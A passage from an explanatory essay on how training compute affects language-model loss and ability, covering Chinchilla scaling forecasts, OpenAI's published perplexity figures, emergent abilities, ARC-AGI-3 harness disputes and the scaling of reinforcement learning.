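With the original constants, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051 and the third by 0.036. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by about 70% as much, or about two thirds as much with the refitted constants. The last row is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and it would require the developer to find 44 trillion tokens of fresh text.

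These returns diminish in a regular way. With the best split, excess loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). γ is 0.15 with the original constants and 0.18 with the refitted ones, so each doubling of compute removes 10 to 12% of the excess loss. Halving the excess takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants and about 50 times with the refitted ones. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, each halving will take between two and three years.

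Loss is an average per token, so the gain from even a 0.07 fall multiplies over a passage. After such a fall, the model gives a typical 100-token passage a probability more than a thousand times higher.

The forecasts are less certain than they look from the formulas. The two sets of constants describe the same experiments, and their predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by only 0.04. Yet reaching a loss of 1.86 takes ten times Chinchilla's compute with one set and a thousand times with the other. Much of this gap comes from their different estimates of the floor, which no experiment has reached. Rounding adds more uncertainty. Since β is given to two digits, its unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.275 to 0.285, which alone could move the original prediction for Chinchilla by about 0.02 either way.

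### Why loss might follow a power law

Zhao and Ren offer one explanation for why larger models have lower error. A model approximates the function it has to learn with a patchwork of simple pieces, and more parameters allow more and smaller pieces. If the function is defined over d dimensions, halving the width of every piece takes 2^d times as many pieces. If the error is proportional to the width of the pieces, it falls as the number of pieces to the power −1/d, which is a power law. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many pieces.

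The exponent is better for smoother landscapes, because curved pieces fit them more closely. It is also better when the data vary in fewer ways, because d counts only the directions in which they vary. A photograph may contain a million numbers, but nearly all combinations of a million numbers look like noise, so real photographs vary in far fewer than a million ways.

Another explanation is that more data lets a model learn rarer features of language. Suppose a model has to learn many separate features, ranked from most to least common, and the feature at rank r occurs with a frequency proportional to r^(−p). Until the model learns that feature, the feature adds an error proportional to r^(−q). After D examples, the model has probably seen the features up to a rank proportional to D^(1/p), because rarer ones have an expected count below one. The errors from all the rarer features add up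 to a total proportional to D^(−(q−1)/p).

If p and q are both 1.5, the exponent is one third, so eight times as much data halves the error. This version optimistically assumes that a model learns a feature the first time it appears in the data. It also assumes a practically endless supply of rare features. If the supply is limited, the error eventually falls much faster than a power law.

In this second explanation, the loss follows a power law because the data do. This is plausible for language, where word frequencies roughly follow a power law known as Zipf's law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must follow a power law for the loss to follow one.

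The researchers generated training data with no power law in it. They linked random pairs among 8,192 points, making about 53,000 links. A random walk starts at one point and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen linked point. The sequence of points it visits serves as a text, with each point as a token. They then trained small two-layer transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) to predict the next point.

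The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error for model size and 24 times for data.

Ordinary sampling statistics can produce a power law in data, which explains part of the result. Learning the walk amounts to learning the probability of moving from each point to each other point. A program could estimate these probabilities by counting moves. Its excess loss would fall as 1/D, because the error in an estimated frequency shrinks as 1/√D and the loss depends on the square of that error. The transformers improved more slowly than this, with an exponent of 0.75 rather than 1.

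Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified real language step by step. They trained language models with four, two and one layers on web text, had each generate new text, and trained further models on that text. The simplest version kept only the probability of each token given the one before it. As the language got simpler, the exponent for model size moved steadily in one direction. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 in the two-layer experiments.

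A power law can appear without structure in the data, but structure affects how steep the law is. In these experiments, it affected the benefit of a larger model more than the benefit of extra text. These results all come from small models, and the same causes may not dominate in frontier models.

A smooth, predictable fall in loss is no sign that a model is acquiring anything like intelligence, although people sometimes use scaling laws to argue that it is. In the experiments, a two-layer network learning a random table showed the same kind of curve. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several of the main scaling results for real language with two layers and only 100 tokens of context.

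### Doubts about the curve fits

Barkeshli and colleagues also criticise the usual formulas, finding that leaving out the floor can make an exponent come out at less than half its proper value. The 2020 laws have no floor, which helps to explain why their exponent for compute is 0.05 when the Chinchilla formula implies 0.15 or more. The 2020 exponent describes the whole loss, while the Chinchilla one describes only the excess loss above the floor.

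The Chinchilla formula has a floor, but it uses the same exponent α at every amount of data and the same exponent β at every model size. Barkeshli and colleagues got better fits by letting the floor and the exponent change with whichever resource they held fixed. They say the Chinchilla formula has little theoretical support and suggest training a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D instead. The network was more accurate on runs they had held out of the fit.

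Fitting a neural network to the results of small runs is a good way to fill gaps between experiments. It is less helpful for forecasting far beyond them, because nothing in the network's design makes its predictions continue in any particular way. A power law has a definite shape, although it may be the wrong one.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter may also not hold for every training setup. Preliminary results from Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that another way of setting initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider may achieve the same loss with fewer parameters. If so, the best number of tokens per parameter would change with the compute budget.

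These doubts are about how fast loss falls and the level at which it stops falling, which matter most to anyone planning a training run much larger than those already done.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Most scaling research uses models that researchers train specifically to study scaling. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of the base models in its commercial line (models after pretraining and before any further training).

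Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same thing as the loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The table's result for Microsoft's MAI-2 comes from the company's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, and uses OpenAI's test set and its way of splitting text into tokens. The more exact figures for OpenAI's middle years come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"). The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

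| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model behind its recent mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94, but the test sets are different. OpenAI tests on its own code, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

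Loss fell slowly for years and then faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope may not last. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) rightly takes the figures as evidence against the idea that pretraining has stopped producing gains.

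They are much weaker evidence about compute, because OpenAI gave no FLOP counts with them. They do rule out steady compute growth under a power law as the only cause. If compute had grown by the same factor every year and nothing else had changed, a power law would have removed the same fraction of the excess loss each year, and the yearly falls would have got smaller, but OpenAI's got larger. So either compute grew faster than before, or methods or data improved, or something in the measurement changed.

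The slow fall in loss between 2022 and 2025 suggests that pretraining compute for OpenAI's main models did not grow fivefold a year. If it had, Chinchilla's exponents imply that the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor, would have shrunk by a little over a fifth each year. The loss fell by only 0.022 a year, so the excess would have been about 0.1 and the floor about 0.8. But OpenAI has since reached a loss well below 0.8. This check is rough because the exponents come from other text.

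That fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. gw offers this as the default explanation unless someone finds a better one, and doesn't claim to have proved it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to AI automating the work. Neither explanation separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

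A more direct hint comes from GPT-4.5, which was larger than GPT-4o, released before it, and o3, released after it. Its loss was about 0.03 lower than theirs. This fits the scaling laws, which imply that a larger model trained with more compute predicts better, although the methods may have differed too.

thezvi reports a concern that the loss figures may not account for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which avoids the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

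The series also leaves out any compute that developers spend after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in his reply to OpenAI. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Kaplan published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models as well. According to IT之家, he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so a competitive model doesn't require the largest compute budget. Outsiders can't work out how much of the fall in loss came from compute, because neither company has published the training compute for every model on its curve.

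## Does a lower prediction error bring greater ability?

Pretraining loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict or don't depend on any one skill. Ability is whether a model can complete a task, such as writing a program that runs. A model can therefore gain a skill while its loss hardly changes. Suppose one token in a thousand requires addition, and the probability a model gives to the right digit rises from 10% to 90%. The model now adds fairly well, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.002. Loss can also fall without improving performance on a given task, for example because the model has got better at predicting surnames.

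### Ten steps in a row

Many tasks require several correct steps in a row, so the success rate on the whole task rises much more abruptly than accuracy on each step. Zhao and Ren work through the simplest case, in which a task has r steps and a model gets each one right with probability q if it got the earlier ones right. The model then completes the task with probability q^r.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
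| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An extra percentage point of accuracy per step adds about 1.3 points to the ten-step success rate when per-step accuracy is near 80%, and about 9 points when it is near 99%. Someone who looked only at the 50-step column would see a model that failed almost every time and then mostly succeeded after one more improvement.

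The formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than q^r.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that performance stays near random up to a critical scale and then rises, and that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted the rise (quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, 2026). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as emergent abilities. If Wei and colleagues were right, developers could forecast a model's loss and still not know what it would be able to do.

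Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer to a long sum with one wrong digit scores zero, just as gibberish does. When researchers instead counted the token changes needed to correct an answer, or measured the probability the model gave to the right tokens, improvement tended to be smooth.

Steady gains in accuracy per step can produce a jump in an exact-match score, so such a jump is not evidence that the model's underlying ability jumped. But people often need the whole answer to be right, so developers still have to forecast the exact-match score, which is hard because small errors in predicted accuracy per step compound. If a developer predicts 99% accuracy per step and gets 98%, success on a 50-step task will be 36% instead of 61%.

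Some jumps in performance remain even when the metric is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy began to improve only once loss fell below a certain level. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same level. The Brier score, which measures squared error, started improving earlier but was no better than random guessing until loss reached that level. On this evidence, loss predicts ability, but lowering it may not improve performance on a particular task until it reaches the threshold.

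Averages can hide jumps as well as create them. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), models trained from different random starting points can fall into two separate groups, so a smooth average across many runs may hide a sudden change in each run. Averaging over questions can also make models look as if they have stopped improving. As models grow, scores on some questions fall and then rise while scores on others rise and then fall, and these changes can cancel out.

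Researchers have forecast real transitions in small models with some success. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied small transformers and an ability with a known precursor inside the network. The ability took about 1.19 times as much training to appear as the precursor did, and the forecast intervals contained the true time in 39 of 40 cases. Loss curves showed which runs would gain the ability sooner but gave no advance warning. The method requires knowing what to look for inside the network, and the paper doesn't claim that it works on frontier models.

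The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Its example is the addition of large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from a change in how people used the models, not from more training compute.

### What a given budget can reach

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score a developer can expect from a fixed pretraining budget. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, mostly of models whose parameters anyone can download. For each budget, they looked for the score that 98% of models fall below after any further training.

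Zhang and colleagues didn't use the best score at each budget because it may be a fluke. One model with about a billion parameters scored 48% on hard maths problems, while the next best model built on the same base model scored 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but note that such spikes can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked questions.

The curve they fitted is a sigmoid, or S-curve, in the logarithm of compute:

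score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log₁₀ C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here y₀ is the score at very low compute, L is the most that compute can add, and a and b set where the rise happens and how steep it is. At 10^24 FLOP, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's training compute, the curves give these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
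| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the estimates hold over time by dividing the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting the curve to one period and checking it against the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

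This is limited evidence that the curve is accurate, because a curve drawn far too high would also pass, with 100% of models below it. A second measure, which accounts for how far the scores are from the curve, was also stable on these four benchmarks. By that measure, averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's error on later models was about a fifth lower than the error from predicting the same score for every budget. Compute therefore helps predict the attainable score, but many models with the same budget score well below it.

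These checks covered only budgets within the range of the earlier models, so they provide little evidence about much larger budgets. In a longer test on new models released up to March 2026, the old curves still marked the upper limit of performance on most tasks.

The main exception was maths, where newer models repeatedly beat the estimate. Instruction-following also shifted, though less. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise could still come from compute, because newer models of a given size may have trained on more text.

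Further training after pretraining also made more difference to maths and instruction-following than to MMLU-Pro, where pretrained models were already close to the attainable score. This fits Tang Jie's view that parameters store knowledge, while other abilities depend more on what developers do afterwards. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim that compute is the only driver of capability.

### Ability and the logarithm of compute

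S-curves like these have led some people to think that ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability. Psychologists use a similar curve in item response theory, a way of scoring tests. They place people and questions on one scale, so a person's chance of a right answer depends on their ability minus the question's difficulty. If a model's chance of success follows the same kind of curve when plotted against log compute, log compute can stand in for ability.

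Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of success on a task. A model that starts with a 10% success rate will rise to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. The gains are 15, 25, 25 and 15 percentage points, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down, even though the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time. The slowdown near the top comes from the test's scale, which ends at 100%.

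Another way to measure ability is by the length of the longest task a model completes half the time. By the q^r formula, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the error per step by a constant factor, this length would grow by nearly the same factor. Ability on this scale would then grow as a power of compute, which is far faster than its logarithm, although the model's answers are the same on either scale.

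The claim that ability is logarithmic in compute therefore depends partly on the units chosen to measure ability. The compute needed to reach a given success rate on a given task does not depend on those units, and developers have to pay for it.

A single scale may not be enough to measure ability. Zhang and colleagues found that three factors together accounted for about 95% of the variation in benchmark scores, but only one of them clearly rose with pretraining compute.

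### Skill on familiar tasks

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark by training it on similar questions. François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have all argued, for different reasons, that scaling produces skill on familiar tasks without general intelligence. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that a system needs to learn how the world works and that predicting text doesn't teach it this. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need explicit rules and symbols as well.

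Chollet, an AI researcher, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A developer can produce almost any particular skill with enough practice data, so Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns something it wasn't prepared for. He co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of tests based on this idea. By ARC Prize's definition, a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can learn whatever people can learn and is just as efficient at learning it.

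ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few solved examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people without special training tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

In that year's competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. By November the best entry had scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, and a paper on very small networks won the top paper award. ARC Prize took the results as a sign that AI still needed new ideas. But cheap entries like these show little about what large models can do, and large commercial models have made clear progress on the puzzles, partly by reasoning for longer before they answer.

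ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, rather than 100%, on the public games.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and controls how much of its own history the model can see. In the table, "official" games are the ones ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard.

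| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | All frontier models tested | Standard | Official | Below 1% |
| By July | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Official | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
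| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Official | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Official | 99.9% |

### How much the harness matters

The two public-game scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same model run with different settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead, the score nearly tripled and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

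ARC Prize later added a similar option, the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapter also preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. It also notes that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

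In response, Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use but rejected harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is a sensible line, because a custom harness can contain much of the solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows that one had already scored 100% on the public games for $2,986 by late July. That harness lets the model have a builder program write and test an executable model of the game before planning.

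The fairest comparison over time uses the Standard harness and the official games. In that setup, the best score rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. The comparison may still not treat companies equally, as The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

### What is left of the objection

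The results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't handle unfamiliar tasks. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This is close to what Marcus and LeCun thought such systems lacked, although ARC Prize was describing what Astra wrote, not the network's internal workings.

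The broader objection still holds, because these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the real world doesn't. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model that created AGI. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim that it is AGI, and said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Critics can reasonably ask for a harder test, but those who do so after every success should also say what result would change their minds.

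None of this shows that compute caused the gains. The models in the table differ in their data and training methods as well as their compute, and ARC Prize reports the cost of running each model but not the compute used to train it. Higher scores don't simply come from using more compute to run a model, either. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer actions.

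Chollet could therefore be right that larger pretraining runs would not have been enough, even though systems built on language models now do very well on his test. To find out, a developer would have to train several versions of one model with the same methods and different amounts of compute, then test them all in the same harness.

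## What does more compute buy in reinforcement learning?

Pretraining uses existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning a model produces its own training material by attempting tasks. Developers therefore need compute both to generate the attempts and to train the model on them. The method suits tasks whose results are easy to check automatically, such as code with a test suite or maths problems with stored answers.

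### From attempts to updates

Many developers use some version of an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, started from a close relative of it. One training step works like this:

1. The program takes 48 problems and has the model attempt each one 16 times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
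2. A verifier scores every attempt, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely, within limits that stop a single update from going too far.
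5. The adjusted model makes the next set of attempts.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training program that saves compute by making a few attempts first and dropping the problem if too many or too few succeed.

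Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even those in mistaken steps of a solution that reached the right answer, so it takes many attempts to distinguish the useful steps. RL also needs some early successes to learn from. A language model with random parameters would almost never produce one, so developers start from a pretrained model, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

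### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 12,288 tokens of thinking and 2,048 tokens of solution in most of their runs. A full-length attempt therefore yields at most one bit for 14,336 tokens.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.94 for that model, or 2.8 bits per token, so 14,336 tokens of text carry about 40,000 bits. Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per token. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it another 6N, against 6N in pretraining. For the same compute, pretraining therefore supplies roughly 53,000 times as much information as reinforcement learning that yields one bit per 14,336-token episode.

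That count overstates pretraining's advantage, because most of the 2.8 bits lie below the formula's floor. The ratio is still about 7,000 if we count only the part above the floor. The bits also differ in value, since a reward records whether the answer was right, which is what the developer cares about. The count helps explain why RL takes so much compute, but it doesn't measure how much ability a given amount of RL adds.

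Hard problems yield even less information. An attempt gives one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.01 bits when it succeeds one time in a thousand. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) says that rewards for the final outcome take little compute but give a weak signal. Developers can have another model score the intermediate steps, which gives a richer signal but takes more compute.

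### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip, here an Nvidia GB200) looking for a scaling law for RL. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. The curve they fitted is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 20% of its gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute raises the pass rate very little unless the developer changes the model, the problems or the method.

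In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later pass rates closely followed the prediction. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, also followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours, up to 45,000. These forecasts are useful, but they extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit the curves, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss.

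The ceiling depended on the method. Starting from the baseline, a different loss function (the formula that turns advantages into updates) raised it considerably. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This small change helps because the program that generates attempts and the program that learns from them round numbers differently, and RL is very sensitive to mismatches between them. Larger batches and allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Using a larger model, Scout, also raised the ceiling, and Scout overtook the small model with a sixth of the small model's RL compute.

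Other choices mainly affected speed. Letting the chips generate and learn at the same time reduced idling, and training reached about the same ceiling sooner. Different ways of normalising the advantages made little difference to the final pass rate.

Design choices don't divide cleanly into those that raise the ceiling and those that speed up training. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. Even with the old loss function, the model reached a similar level, but more slowly. Several of the fixes may correct the same instability, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

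The ceilings matter for the claim that compute drives capability. In pretraining, a developer can often make up for a mediocre recipe with more compute. But if the fitted curves for reinforcement learning are right, no amount of compute would have raised the baseline from 0.52 to 0.61.

### Are the gains log-linear?

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that performance on RL tasks is log-linear in training length, so each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks, not just maths contests, and that pretraining scales the same way. He gave no figures. Patel had just said there was no publicly known scaling law for RL, although Khatri and colleagues had published one four months earlier.

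A log-linear law and an S-curve are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They differ at the end, where the S-curve levels off and the log-linear law keeps rising. Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so a log-linear trend in them has to flatten eventually, but there is little public evidence on when that happens.

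Two companies have since published charts that support Amodei. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in success on training problems and smooth gains on tasks the model hadn't trained on. Microsoft AI reports log-linear improvement over thousands of steps. Meta measured compute in training steps, which can't be converted to FLOP without knowing how much text the model generated in each step.

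Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the log-linear curve with the S-curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a run on maths problems stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while a run on maths and code levelled off, in line with the S-curve. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.

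They also found that gains on maths don't reliably carry over to other tasks. After the same maths training, the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions on many of those tasks. This is consistent with Amodei's emphasis on broad training, since the models were trained only on maths.

Whether RL looks predictable can depend on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents, not language models, to play two video games. The average game score was a poor basis for forecasts. Forecasts from an Elo rating, which reflects how often one agent outscores another on the same level, held at up to a hundred times the compute. The rating rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent with ten times the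 compute wins about four times out of five. But Zheng and colleagues argue that not every environment has a scaling law. In one of their games, the best model size didn't grow steadily with the compute budget.

The most informative result on how to split compute between pretraining and RL comes from chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Success rose log-linearly with RL compute over the range they fitted, and more steeply for models pretrained on more data. Pretraining loss also predicted the score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. According to their fitted law, the best share of total compute for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. They found a similar pattern in a small test with a billion-parameter language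 model trained on maths.

At least in these small models, a better pretrained model gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so RL compute doesn't simply substitute for pretraining compute.

### Longer answers or better ones?

RL also increases the compute a model uses after training, because it teaches the model to write longer chains of thought. Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that these longer chains explain most of the gain from reasoning models. In one comparison he used, RL improved a model's answers at a fixed chain length, but chains about 30 times as long improved them more. The model could use the extra length productively only after RL.

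Ord then estimated how much accuracy improves with compute from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, an American high-school maths competition, against the logarithm of compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord estimates that each chart covers a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take roughly a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

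While RL used a tiny share of training compute, scaling it up added little to the total. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, multiplying RL by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that RL scaling was close to its practical limit, and that matching the jump between two GPT generations would take a million times more RL compute.

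The difference in slope is reasonably robust. Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing gains, but the RL gain is also about half the inference gain when measured in log-odds. A later chart for o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold, which is slightly better than his rule implies.

Dividing the credit between RL and answer length is harder. Suppose a base model scores 20% however long it writes, while the RL-trained model scores 35% with short answers and 80% with long ones. The 45 points that longer answers add after RL depend on both the training and the extra tokens, so they can't be credited to either alone. Ord is right that users have to pay for the long answers every time, but that doesn't mean RL contributed only the 15-point gain on short answers.

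Later evidence is mixed on how much of RL's gains come from longer answers. Microsoft AI raised the cap on answers from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training, so the gains on its charts come from some mixture of RL and length. Khatri and colleagues also found that longer answers raised the ceiling on performance. But RL can evidently improve a model's use of each token as well. When Meta penalised its model for thinking too long, the model learned to solve problems on some tests, including AIME, with far fewer tokens before its answers grew again.

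Ord's exchange rates probably aren't fixed, either. OpenAI's published losses for o1 and o3 are almost identical, so his charts show RL applied to base models of about the same quality. If the chess result holds for large language models, a better base model would gain more from the same RL. The million-fold figure is especially fragile because it comes from multiplying several rough estimates in orders of magnitude. Ord assumes RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference. If it needed one and a half times as many, the figure would fall from a million to about 32,000.

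He also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. This weakens his forecast of slower progress from compute, but not his claim that progress through RL alone takes a lot of compute. Developers publish too little about how much compute they use for RL for outsiders to check that claim on current models.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

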